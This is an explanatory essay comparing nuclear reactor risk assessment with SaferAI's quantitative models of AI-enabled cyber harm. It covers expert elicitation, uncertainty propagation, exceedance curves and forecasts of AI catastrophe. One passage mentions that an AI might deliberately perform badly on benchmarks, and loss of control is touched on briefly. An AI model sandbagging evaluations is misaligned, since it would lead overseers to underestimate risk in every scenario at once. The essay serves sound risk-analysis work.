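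- **Qualitatively**, by identifying causes and how they interact without any numbers. This is for new or very uncertain paths.

Assessors have to record which approach they used and why. Even then, two teams could use the same operator for the same step and reach very different estimates, because the operator labels what happens without quantifying it.

Numbers come in when the assessor places the whole scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band. For likelihood, the framework suggests a short formula, which Murray and colleagues quote:

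P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

With made-up values of 50%, 10% and 20%, the probability is 1%. The last factor covers everything between misuse and harm, so one number replaces the plume, dose and evacuation models. SaferAI instead gives each step in the attack its own probability. SaferAI includes the spread of damage after a successful attack in a dollar figure per success, and "PRA for AI" includes it in the severity band, but neither calculates how the damage spreads.

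The formula's wording also fits misuse better than accidents, although Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to consider AI systems that fail at useful tasks as well as those that succeed at harmful ones. Nobody misuses the diagnostic system in their example, so an assessor would have to replace the middle factor with something like the probability that the system makes serious errors in use.

### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

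Researchers can test a plume model by releasing a harmless tracer gas and measuring it at different distances. A plume obeys the same physics in every accident, so the results will still apply ten years later. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly contrast engineered systems, which follow "immutable physics", with AI systems, whose behavior can change with every new release or round of training.

The people involved change too. Murray and colleagues cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another. After police disrupted LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, the average payment to its users fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. A damage estimate may therefore be badly wrong a year later, even if AI played no part in the change.

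Attackers, unlike the weather, respond to their chances, so more of them will presumably try an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success.

Reactor analysis and AI failure analysis are most alike in modeling protective actions, because both have to predict human behavior. But evacuating doesn't change where the plume goes, whereas a company that fixes a vulnerability stops every later attacker from using it.

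SaferAI assumes that defenses stay fixed even as AI improves, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a small water utility, but it is harder to assume for large technology companies, which can use the same AI models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Cyber models can still be tested. Murray and colleagues report that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per attacker once AI saturates BountyBench, large enough for companies that track attacks to notice. The absence of a rise would count against the model, but the cause of any rise would be harder to establish because AI capabilities and attack numbers are both changing all the time. Murray and colleagues also plan to publish predictions before controlled studies that compare people's performance with and without AI. Such a study could test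 a single step of the model under fixed conditions, much as a tracer release tests a plume model, but it couldn't show how many criminals would use the AI or how their victims would respond.

### Adding up the parts or asking for the total

The reader who doubted the nuclear comparison in the online discussion of SaferAI's cyber models also thought that a model that multiplies fixed factors would miss some economic effects. If AI makes an attack more profitable, the number of attacks could soar. If companies lose too much money, they will spend more on defense, and each further attack will achieve less. The easiest targets may also run out. The reader suggested showing experts a new AI model, telling them what it can do and asking them to estimate the total yearly damage. Experts who estimate a total can account for these effects and use much more information about the AI than its benchmark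 scores.

The responses of attackers and victims could greatly change the amount of harm. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. If nothing else changes, harm doubles. If the profits also attract twice as many attackers, harm quadruples. If victims then improve their defenses until the success rate returns to its original level, harm falls to double the original amount, which is half of what a model with fixed defenses would give.

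SaferAI's method captures part of this. SaferAI instructs experts to consider whether AI will attract more attackers, so an expert who expects higher profits can give a higher number. The method has no equivalent place for an expert to say how defenders will respond.

One of SaferAI's modelers agreed in the discussion that the fixed structure was probably the biggest weakness for now, but doubted that asking experts for a total would work better. Experts had told the team that narrow questions were easier to think about. They often interpreted even a narrow question differently, and with a single broad question they might each imagine a different scenario without anyone noticing. The modeler also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996, referenced in a textbook, in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates, but said they were old and might not apply.

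SaferAI could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the model worse. The modeler also argued that a total doesn't show which part of an attack AI helps with most, and that defenders need this information to decide where to spend money.

The reader was not persuaded by the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. SaferAI chose that structure, so the agreement could hide a large uncertainty. The modeler replied that some disagreement about totals arises because people imagine different scenarios, and that narrow questions help separate this from real differences of opinion.

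Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but inevitably leave out some routes that an expert would have considered in a broader estimate. Experts may also have different mechanisms in mind for different steps, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could actually happen. They therefore avoid splitting a step when there are good data on how often it succeeds overall.

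The reader's point about defenses seems right and is a good reason to distrust the totals from these models, but it is less of a reason to stop estimating their parts separately. If a direct estimate of $500 million turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell whether the expert misjudged the number of attackers or the damage they do. SaferAI wanted to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find unrealistic parts of the detailed models, but had not done so because of the time and cost. That comparison would show where the two methods disagree, but finding out which is more accurate would still require data on actual losses.

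### Harms without an attacker or a baseline

SaferAI limits its claims to harms that involve an actor, a sequence of steps that the analyst can separate, and a measurable result. Murray and colleagues believe that this covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labor market. Thousands of employers who each decide to hire fewer people are not making attempts that succeed or fail, so an analyst would have nothing to enter for the first three factors.

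Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline, since people can't lose control of an AI that doesn't exist. All of the risk is therefore added risk, and an analyst has to estimate its absolute size without past losses to start from. For a cyberattack, by contrast, an expert can start with 200 attempts a year and estimate how AI would change that number. In the online discussion, SaferAI's modeler said the team was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

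## Estimating the inputs and carrying their uncertainty through

Nobody has records of how many criminals would take up ransomware if AI could solve every task in BountyBench, so SaferAI had to ask people, and then a language model, for estimates. Reactor analysts had a similar problem in the 1980s with questions such as how much hydrogen a melting core would give off. They used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists, and carried the experts' uncertainty through to the final risk estimate.

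### Ranges instead of best estimates

*Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* says that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study lacked a comprehensive uncertainty analysis. The NRC tried to provide one in NUREG-1150. Analysts had often given each input a single "best" value, even when they knew very little about it. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, the 1990 summary of NUREG-1150, warns that a risk calculated from such values has no simple relation to the mean or median of the full range of possible risks. The NRC therefore used probability distributions for the most uncertain inputs.

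Analysts could base the distributions on data where there were good records, such as for equipment failures. For 28 important questions without widely accepted data, the agency set up seven panels of 3 to 10 experts from industry, universities, the NRC and its contractors. Project staff and other specialists supplied distributions for less important inputs.

The experts first learned about common errors in estimating probabilities, especially overconfidence, and practiced on almanac questions with known answers. They then had one to four months to study the issues, run calculations and break the questions into parts. At a final meeting they discussed their methods but not their numbers, because people in a group may unconsciously change their answers to agree. Each expert usually gave their numbers afterward in a private interview with two project staff, one trained in elicitation and one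 who knew the subject. The staff weighted the experts equally because studies had found that this simple rule worked best.

To combine the distributions, the NRC needed to run its models many times. In ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this until the results form a distribution. The NRC used a more efficient method, Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 runs, the computer divides each input's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice and combines the values of different inputs at random. This guarantees one value from the top 1% of each input's distribution, which 100 ordinary random draws would have a 37% chance of missing.

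The NRC reported the results as a mean, a median, and 5th and 95th percentiles. It warned that a few very high values could dominate the mean, and that an estimated mean could vary by about a factor of two depending only on which samples the computer drew. It also called the results subjective because many of the inputs were. Sampling shows what the experts' beliefs imply when combined, but it doesn't make those beliefs more accurate.

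The NRC sometimes kept expert opinions separate instead of combining them into one distribution. Two large programs had used expert panels to estimate how often earthquakes of different strengths would occur at American plants, and their results differed. The agency considered both equally valid and published a set of earthquake results based on each. Readers could then see how much the answer depended on which panels they trusted, which they couldn't have seen from an average.

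### What NUREG-1150 left fixed

The distributions in NUREG-1150 covered the frequency of accidents, the behavior of the melting core and containment, and the release of radioactive material, but not the effects of that material beyond the plant. The NRC had also planned to study the uncertainty in the consequence model, but its schedule didn't allow this. The published ranges for deaths and population dose therefore include uncertainty about how much material escapes, but not about how fast it settles or how many cancers a given dose causes.

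The NRC's ranges include variation in the weather, which the agency represented with about 160 sets of conditions for each site. The agency also tested different assumptions about emergency response. The main case assumed that 99.5% of people within 10 miles evacuated. In other cases, everyone evacuated, everyone sheltered before moving away, or people moved only after the plume had passed. These tests showed how much evacuation mattered, but the NRC didn't assign probabilities to the alternatives or include them in the ranges.

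Later work began to fill this gap. In 1991 the NRC and the European Commission started a joint project to have experts estimate probability distributions for the inputs of MACCS and its European counterpart, COSYMA. Between 2010 and 2019 the NRC carried out three studies in which it varied inputs to both the accident model and MACCS, as described in its *Summary of the Uncertainty Analyses for the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project*.

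In the first of these studies, analysts simulated more than 800 variations of a long loss of electrical power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC called it the first study of its kind to examine both sources of uncertainty together. In *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*, Bixler, Osborn and colleagues separated four types of uncertainty in the consequences, including uncertainty in the release itself. Separating them helps an analyst decide whether to spend more time studying the melting core or what happens outside the plant.

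Researchers also compared Latin hypercube sampling with ordinary random sampling for this accident, using three sets of 1,000 runs for each. Both methods gave stable estimates of cancer risk. Estimates of early death were less stable beyond two miles because most runs produced no early deaths there, so the average depended on a few runs. Estimating a rare outcome takes many runs, even with an efficient sampling method.

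The recent Level 3 project covers far more accidents than these studies. In its overview reports, the NRC added a sensitivity analysis, which repeated the calculation with different assumptions about equipment and modeling. Sancaktar and colleagues found this way that newer equipment lowered the cancer risk by more than a third. Such an analysis shows how much the answer changes under a different assumption, but not how likely that assumption is to be correct, so its lowest and highest results shouldn't be read as 5th and 95th percentiles. The NRC also cautions that it simplified some parts of the project because time, resources and plant information were limited.

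### Why analysts keep the weather separate

Estimates of the harm from a release vary with the weather and with uncertain inputs such as the deposition velocity. The expected harm averages over the weather, but it remains uncertain if the inputs are. Suppose a release would kill nobody in dry weather and about 100 people in rain, and that it rains 10% of the time. The expected number of deaths is 10. If the analyst thinks the number of deaths in rain could be anywhere from 30 to 300, the expected number could be anywhere from 3 to 30.

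Reporting only "0 to 300 deaths" would hide two useful facts. Nine out of ten releases would kill nobody, and better research could narrow the range of 30 to 300 deaths for a release in the rain but couldn't change how often it rains. Emergency planners therefore need to prepare for a release in the rain however good the research is.

Analysts can separate the effect of chance from the effect of limited knowledge by running one simulation inside another. They draw one set of values for the uncertain inputs, run the model with those values for every type of weather, and plot the results as an exceedance curve. Then they repeat the process with other sets of values. This produces the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick recommended, in which each curve shows the effect of chance and the differences between the curves show the effect of limited knowledge.

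If an analyst instead drew a new deposition velocity for each hour of weather, errors in that value would tend to cancel out when the results were averaged. But a deposition velocity that is wrong for one hour is probably wrong in the same direction for many others, so adding more weather samples would make the average look more precise without making it more accurate.

Analysts can't always cleanly separate chance from lack of knowledge. A safety valve may fail at random, for example, while engineers are also unsure how often valves of that type fail. For this reason, analysts studying the Surry plant in Virginia treated valve failures as partly a matter of chance.

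### How SaferAI questions its experts

SaferAI collects estimates using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first make their own estimates and write down their reasons. They then discuss one another's answers without having to reach agreement, revise their own if they wish, and send them back to be combined.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for four numbers for each quantity: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the low and high values. An expert might give an attack step a 15% chance of success, with a plausible range of 5% to 40%, and be 80% confident in that range. Asking for a range and then for confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence.

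The procedure resembles the one in NUREG-1150, but the experts see each other's numbers before giving their final answers:

| | NUREG-1150 | SaferAI's ransomware study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Seven panels of 3 to 10 | One group of 9 |
| Training | Lessons on bias and practice questions | Forecasting advice and short calibration exercises |
| Discussion | Methods and evidence, but not final numbers | First estimates and reasons |
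| Final answers | Usually a private interview | A second written round |
| Weights | Equal | Equal |

Seeing other people's estimates can help an expert notice that they misunderstood a question, but it can also pull everyone toward the same mistake. The NRC was more worried about the second. SaferAI's first round gives some protection against it, because the experts commit to an answer before the discussion.

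The process takes a lot of work. In Murray and colleagues' cyber report, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, or 50 sets of answers per round. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited accepted. People willing to do this much work may have different views from those who declined, though it is hard to say in which direction.

To use the answers in a simulation, SaferAI fits a curve to each one. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is:

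mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Here *a* and *b* are the lower and upper limits and *m* is the most likely value. If the most likely number of criminal groups is 10 and the limits are 5 and 75, the mean is 20. The mean is twice the most likely number because the upper limit is much farther from that number than the lower limit is.

SaferAI then connects the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The benchmark scores sit at the top and affect the factors below them. For each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's answers and calculates the yearly harm. Picking a new expert for each factor would lose the connections between one person's answers. Using the same expert throughout a run preserves them, so someone's pessimism about both the number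 of attackers and their success rate is reflected in the same estimate of harm.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities than for probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity such as the number of attackers has no such limit. The variation in quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

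They also tested whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if those experts knew their colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts apparently adjusted their ranges much better than others. This doesn't show which experts were right, since the whole group could be wrong. Some answers were also odd. One expert estimated a value about a third of the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI capability.

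### Using a language model as the expert

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The instructions in the methodology paper tell the model to reason through each estimate, check whether it makes sense and remember that it has been overconfident in the past. SaferAI tried a second round of estimates, but it made little difference to their quality, so the team used only one round.

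Murray and colleagues compared the language model's simulated experts with the nine human experts on the small-firm ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

Differences like these can produce a large gap in the total. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each half the human estimates, their estimate of total harm would be one eighth as large. This helps explain how the human estimates of AI's effect could be more than ten times higher even though the two groups nearly agreed on the probabilities.

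Human experts' distributions of total risk had longer upper tails for more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such systems. Those of the experts simulated by the language model showed no clear pattern. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, although the instructions said that the more capable AI could solve both.

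The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been too similar. More seriously, all five came from the same language model, so they probably shared many of its mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people who reached their answers separately.

This doesn't prove that the human experts were more accurate. They may have overestimated AI's effect, and there were no actual losses from such an AI to compare with either set of estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so a newer model might give quite different answers. For now, the results of the other eight scenarios deserve the most caution where they depend on numbers of attackers or amounts of money.

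### How much a reviewer can check

In SaferAI's test, one reviewer objected to all three false probabilities out of twelve. The team had warned that some values might be false, without saying which, so the reviewer was probably looking harder for mistakes than usual.

The appendix to the methodology paper shows what happened to each number:

| Attack step | Original best guess | False value | Reviewer's response |
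|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' software | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining more control of the system | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer moved in the right direction each time, but two of the objections were mild. The false value of 85% was also within the original range of 20% to 90%, so an expert could have accepted it as plausible.

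Three successes are weak evidence of how often a reviewer would catch mistakes in general. Someone who noticed only 37% of false values would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The published comments cover only the three false values, so they don't show how often the reviewer objected to genuine ones, and a reviewer who objected to every value would also have caught all three.

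The experiment measured only whether the reviewer agreed with SaferAI, and both could have been wrong. If both had read the same misleading industry survey, for example, the reviewer would have approved a wrong number. Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers given a finished model will stay too close to its numbers. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then try to agree, but this would cost more.

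### When several inputs are wrong together

Reactor analysts learned to look for failures with a shared cause. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail about once in every million times they are needed. But if 10% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as the same faulty repair, both will fail about once in every 10,000 times. NUREG-1150 used a version of this calculation, called the beta factor method.

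Estimates can also share a cause of error. An expert who misjudges how well small firms defend their computers could be wrong in the same direction at every step of an attack. The conditional probabilities in SaferAI's chain account for links between the steps, but not for this kind of shared error.

A textbook example shows how much this matters. Suppose the yearly harm is the product of three factors:

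harm = number of attackers × successful attacks per attacker × damage per attack

Suppose also that each factor is uncertain by a factor of 10, meaning that its 95th percentile is ten times its median. Each has a lognormal distribution, which forms a bell curve when plotted on a scale where every step multiplies the value by the same amount. If the three factors are independent, it is unlikely that all of them are very high at once. The uncertainty in the product is then:

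10^√3 ≈ 54

If they always rise and fall together, it is:

10³ = 1,000

With a median harm of $10 million a year, the results are:

| Relationship between the factors | 95th percentile divided by median | 95th percentile of yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54 | $540 million |
| Partly related (correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms) | 280 | $2.8 billion |
| Always move together | 1,000 | $10 billion |

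The median and the uncertainty about each factor are the same in every row, but only the first row would pass if a regulator required the 95th percentile to be below $1 billion. An analyst who doesn't mention dependence has usually assumed that there is none, because a simple simulation draws each factor separately. That assumption makes the final range too narrow when the factors tend to rise together, and too wide when high values of one tend to go with low values of another, for example if more attackers meant less money for each.

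Drawing all the factors from one expert, as SaferAI does, captures disagreements between experts, but not an individual expert's doubts. An expert who isn't sure whether AI will be very useful to criminals would, for that reason, give wide ranges for both the number of attackers and their success rate. The simulation draws from these ranges separately, so a single run can combine a large increase in attackers with almost no improvement in their success rate.

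Murray and colleagues describe statistical methods that could add the missing links between factors, but left them out to keep the first version simple. Even without those methods, running the model once with independent factors and once with closely related ones would at least show readers how much assuming independence changes the results.

### Signs that the uncertainty went wrong along the way

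An "expected" loss calculated by multiplying medians or best guesses is one warning sign. In the textbook example, each factor has a mean about 2.7 times its median. If the factors are independent, the mean of the product is about 19 times the product of the medians, so an analyst who multiplied the medians would report $10 million instead of about $190 million. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to give their most likely value and that combining these values directly is statistically unsound. Their $102 million baseline for ransomware is therefore a rough central figure rather than the expected yearly loss. They use means from the simulation to calculate how much AI increases the harm.

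Another is a total whose range is surprisingly narrow compared with the ranges of its parts. Suppose nine scenarios each have an expected loss of $100 million, give or take 60%. The total is uncertain by only about 20% if the errors are independent, because many of them cancel out, but by 60% if they all come from the same mistaken assumption. SaferAI's scenarios share several assumptions, since they use the same two benchmarks and mostly the same language model in the role of expert.

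Murray and colleagues give a particularly serious example in their methodology paper. Benchmark scores may understate what an AI can do, either because testers didn't get its best performance or because the AI deliberately did badly. This would lower the risk estimates in every scenario at once, and asking more experts about the number of attackers wouldn't correct the error. Murray and colleagues expect including this possibility to affect the results more than any other input.

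An interval can also mislead readers if it doesn't distinguish chance from lack of knowledge. Suppose an attack happens about once in 50 years and costs $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and an analyst who is unsure of the frequency might give a range of $30 million to $300 million. That range can be reasonable for the average annual loss, but the loss in any single year is unlikely to fall within it. Most years will have no loss, and a year with one attack will have a loss of $5 billion.

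SaferAI tries to prevent this confusion by telling its simulated experts to estimate the average success rate and give a range for their uncertainty about that average, not for the variation between attacks. Its simulation includes only this kind of uncertainty. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would model chance variation separately, as reactor analysts do with the weather, but they haven't used it. Their ranges therefore describe uncertainty about the expected yearly damage. The methodology paper's abstract, however, gives the probability that annual cyber damages exceed some amount as an example of a useful result. To estimate that probability for an actual year, they would also need to model how much losses vary from year to year.

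## Handling rare and very severe outcomes

An estimate of one expected death a year can describe a hazard that kills one person every year, or one that kills a million people once in a million years. After 50 years, the first would have killed about 50 people, and anyone could check the estimate against the records. The second would have had a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing anyone, so 50 years without a death would be almost no evidence about whether the estimate is right.

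A limit on expected harm can treat frequent, smaller losses and rare disasters alike. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends basing limits on AI misuse on expected harm, partly so that regulators can compare companies directly. Suppose the limit is $1 billion a year. One AI model might add $900 million of fraud every year, and another might add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $900 billion disaster. Both would pass, because each adds $900 million a year in expected harm. Expected harm is useful for ranking companies, but a regulator would need more information to tell these two models apart.

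### From an average to a curve

An exceedance curve keeps the information that an average loses. Cooper and colleagues' earthquake example has eight release categories but only four different population doses, because the two states of pool damage have the same consequences. Adding up their frequencies from the worst dose down gives four points on a curve:

| Total dose within 50 miles, at least (person-rem) | Frequency (per year of reactor operation) | About once in |
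|---|---|---|
| 2.36 million | 2.7E-09 | 380 million years |
| 2.24 million | 7.8E-09 | 130 million years |
| 1.08 million | 1.6E-08 | 64 million years |
| 963,000 | 3.1E-08 | 32 million years |

The area under this curve is the expected dose, 0.041 person-rem per year, which matches the figure Cooper and colleagues report. A reader who has only this average cannot reconstruct the curve.

The real curve would extend further in both directions, because each dose in the table is an average over the weather. If an analyst plotted every weather sample separately, a release that blew toward a city in the rain would appear as a separate point with a much lower frequency.

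### Limits on large accidents

When the harm is deaths, engineers call the graph an F-N curve, for frequency and number. A country can set a limit by drawing a line across the graph and requiring a plant's whole curve to stay below it. The usual form of the line is:

F(n) = C / nᵃ

*F(n)* is the highest allowed frequency of accidents that kill at least *n* people. *C* sets the height of the line, and *a* sets its steepness. If *a* is 1, an accident ten times as deadly may happen a tenth as often. In the Dutch rule, 1E-03 / n², *a* is 2, so it may happen only a hundredth as often. A line with an *a* of 1 and the same limit at 10 deaths would allow accidents with 1,000 deaths 100 times as often as the Dutch rule does. The British targets apply at one point instead of along a line. The stricter of the two, 1E-07 for 100 deaths, equals the Dutch limit for that number of deaths.

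People disagree about whether *a* should be more than 1. Supporters of a steeper line argue that a thousand deaths at once cause harm that is not measured by the number of deaths. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and destroy trust in the people who were supposed to prevent it. Estimates for large accidents are also less reliable, because there have been fewer of them to learn from, and a stricter limit leaves some room for error.

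Opponents reply that a death is no worse for the victim because other people died on the same day. A steep line can also favor the plant with more expected deaths. Suppose one plant could have an accident that kills 100 people, with a frequency of 9E-08 per year, and another could have an accident that kills 1,000, with a frequency of 2E-09 per year. Only the first plant meets the Dutch rule, although its expected deaths are 4.5 times as high.

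Some of this disagreement would disappear if analysts counted the lost homes and other damage separately, as a Level 3 analysis already can. Giving extra weight to a disaster is easier to defend if a society could not recover from it, since no number of smaller accidents spread over time would have the same effect.

### Severe releases and ordinary ones

In the NRC's 2026 results, the worst accidents add very little to the average. Dividing the yearly risks that Cooper and colleagues report by the release frequencies gives the harm from an average release of each kind:

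| Source of release | Frequency (per year) | Cancer death risk, 0–10 miles | Total dose, 0–50 miles (person-rem) | Cost, 0–50 miles (2015 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor at power, all hazards | 1.6E-04 | 4.0E-04 | 170,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Both reactors, power loss caused by weather | 5.5E-07 | 6.1E-04 | 250,000 | $2.2 billion |
| Both reactors, size 6 earthquake | 2.5E-06 | 7.4E-04 | 380,000 | $3.9 billion |
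| Spent fuel pools, all hazards | 5.8E-07 | 1.1E-03 | 900,000 | $14 billion |
| Both reactors and the pools, size 6 earthquake | 3.1E-08 | 1.8E-03 | 1.3 million | $19 billion |

For a person living within 10 miles, an average release in the last row is about 4.5 times as dangerous as one in the first row. But it is about 5,000 times rarer, so it adds less than 0.1% as much risk per year.

The combined accident looks worse by the other measures. Its total dose is about 8 times that of a single-reactor accident, and its cost is about 13 times as high. Relocation, which limits doses near the plant but costs money, probably explains part of the gap. Even so, the combined accident's expected yearly cost is only about 0.3% of the single-reactor accident's.

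Cooper and colleagues warn that the combined consequences can't be compared directly with the others because the analyses differ in scope. The first row covers every hazard in the study, while the last covers one size of earthquake and a few selected releases. The results for the pools also include periods when a reactor is shut down, but the combined results don't. They still conclude that the combined risk is substantially lower. That conclusion seems safe for the reactor at power, because the omitted accidents would have to add hundreds of times the modeled combined risk to equal the reactor's. The pools' yearly risk is only 11 to 14 times the combined risk, depending on the measure, so the omissions could matter more there. The ratio of 4.5 also depends on which releases the team selected.

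### Ignoring accidents below a cutoff

If rare accidents add so little, an analyst might save time by leaving them out. The NRC did this in its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which began with two plants that volunteered, Peach Bottom and Surry. The agency considered older studies too pessimistic and wanted more realistic estimates.

The NRC's *SOARCA Process, Step 1* explains that the team selected accident scenarios expected to damage the core more than once in a million years. The team used a lower cutoff, once in ten million years, for accidents that could release much more radioactive material because the containment fails early or the material bypasses it. The project also left out spent fuel pools and terrorism. The NRC studies attacks in a separate analysis that it doesn't publish.

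The agency defends the cutoff in *Frequently Asked Questions About State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)*. It wanted to focus on accidents that were more likely to contribute to the risk. It also argued that estimated probabilities for extremely unlikely events are "highly suspect", because nobody has experience to check them against. The staff did consider some scenarios below the cutoffs if the consequences could be high. The NRC also points out that the cutoff is a hundred times smaller than its safety goal.

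That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the cutoff applies to each scenario separately and a plant has many. If a hundred scenarios each happened once in two million years, all of them would fall below the cutoff, but one of them would happen every 20,000 years on average. Analysts can also unintentionally push a scenario below the cutoff by dividing it into narrower ones.

Members of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, had doubts early on. At a meeting in July 2007, one of them, George Apostolakis, asked the staff, "Do you need to have a cutoff frequency?" The committee wanted new Level 3 assessments, which have a much broader scope. It accepted that these would take far more work than SOARCA, but told the NRC to do at least a limited set for the pilot plants as a check on the results.

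In April 2008 the committee wrote again about how the staff were choosing accidents. The staff replied in May with *Sequence Selection Approach for the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (2008). A note accompanying the letter records one commissioner's view that further PRA work should not hold up SOARCA.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists suspected that the NRC had set up the project to produce reassuring answers. *Panic on the 18th Floor?* (Lyman, 2011) recounts that preliminary results from 2007 for a long power loss at Peach Bottom projected no early deaths and 25 cancer deaths, or no cancer deaths if newly required emergency measures worked. A 1982 study had projected 92 early deaths and 2,700 cancer deaths. Better physics or a narrower choice of accidents could explain much of the difference, but outsiders couldn't tell which because the NRC had not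 released the details. According to notes from the 2007 meeting, the staff agreed that a more comprehensive study "would certainly be desirable" but said it would go well beyond what the Commission had asked for.

Lyman also obtained staff emails from early 2011 about a rumored new result of 120 early deaths. In one, a staff member wrote that any number above zero "would be suspect". Lyman acknowledged that the writer may just have been surprised by a change in the results, but thought it sounded like political interference.

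By May 2012 the advisory committee was more positive and told the NRC that SOARCA was "a major step forward" in analyzing selected accident sequences. The NRC later summarized the results for all three plants it had studied and reported essentially no risk of early death in the modeled scenarios. The newer Level 3 project covered many more accidents and also found almost no such risk, though neither project analyzed sabotage. The critics were right that SOARCA couldn't establish a plant's total risk, but there is little sign so far that its cutoff left out many early deaths from accidents.

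The combined accident at the reactors and pools has a frequency of 3.1E-08 per year, which would fall below both of SOARCA's cutoffs. Dropping it would barely change the yearly risk, but an emergency planner would lose the most severe release in the table. A fixed cutoff also becomes less suitable as plants get safer. Newer reactors typically have core damage frequencies at least ten times lower than older ones, so an accident expected once in a million years can be a large part of their total risk.

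### AI forecasts at different severities

For AI, a few published forecasts can serve as rough points on an exceedance curve. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about disasters of two sizes. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard the institute launched in September, on which AI models forecast the larger disaster.

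| Event by the end of 2050 | Forecaster | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Panel, median expert | 62% |
| | Panel, median superforecaster | 70% |
| | Panel, general public | 35% |
| AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more | Panel, median expert | 2% |
| | Dashboard, median of four models | 6% |
| | Dashboard, lowest and highest model | 1.5% and 7.5% |

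A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people. Between the two thresholds, deaths rise by a factor of about 16 million, while the experts' probability falls only about 30-fold. The comparison is rough because an event can reach the lower threshold through damage alone, but the curve still falls far more slowly than any of the reactor limits would allow.

This has a large effect on the average. Multiplying each probability by its threshold gives 31 deaths for the smaller event (62% of 50) and 16 million for the catastrophe (2% of 800 million). Estimating expected harm would require the rest of the curve, but these products suggest that nearly all of an average based on these forecasts would come from the catastrophe. Replacing the panel's 2% with the dashboard's 6% would roughly triple the average, whatever the forecasts for smaller accidents. In the reactor results, by contrast, the most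 severe release adds less than a thousandth to the yearly cancer risk.

The forecasts also give the chance of an event over about 24 years, whereas a reactor curve gives a frequency per year. A single yearly frequency would not describe the forecasts well, because the experts expected the risk to change. Their median probability of catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2050 figure also depended on how fast AI progresses, and Kaplan and Garrick would have drawn a separate curve for each case. The experts put it at 1% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and at 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

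### How far to trust the forecasts

The panel is part of a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It counts an event as a catastrophe if AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The dashboard's definition is an event that kills at least 10% of the population, with AI as the "proximate cause". A war in which AI helped to choose the targets might meet one definition but not the other, or two forecasters might disagree about whether it met either.

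The experts and superforecasters thought that the smaller event, if it happens at all, was as likely as not to come by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to result from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The survey doesn't give a probability for each cause, so a reader can't tell how far the 62% would fall if power grids were better protected.

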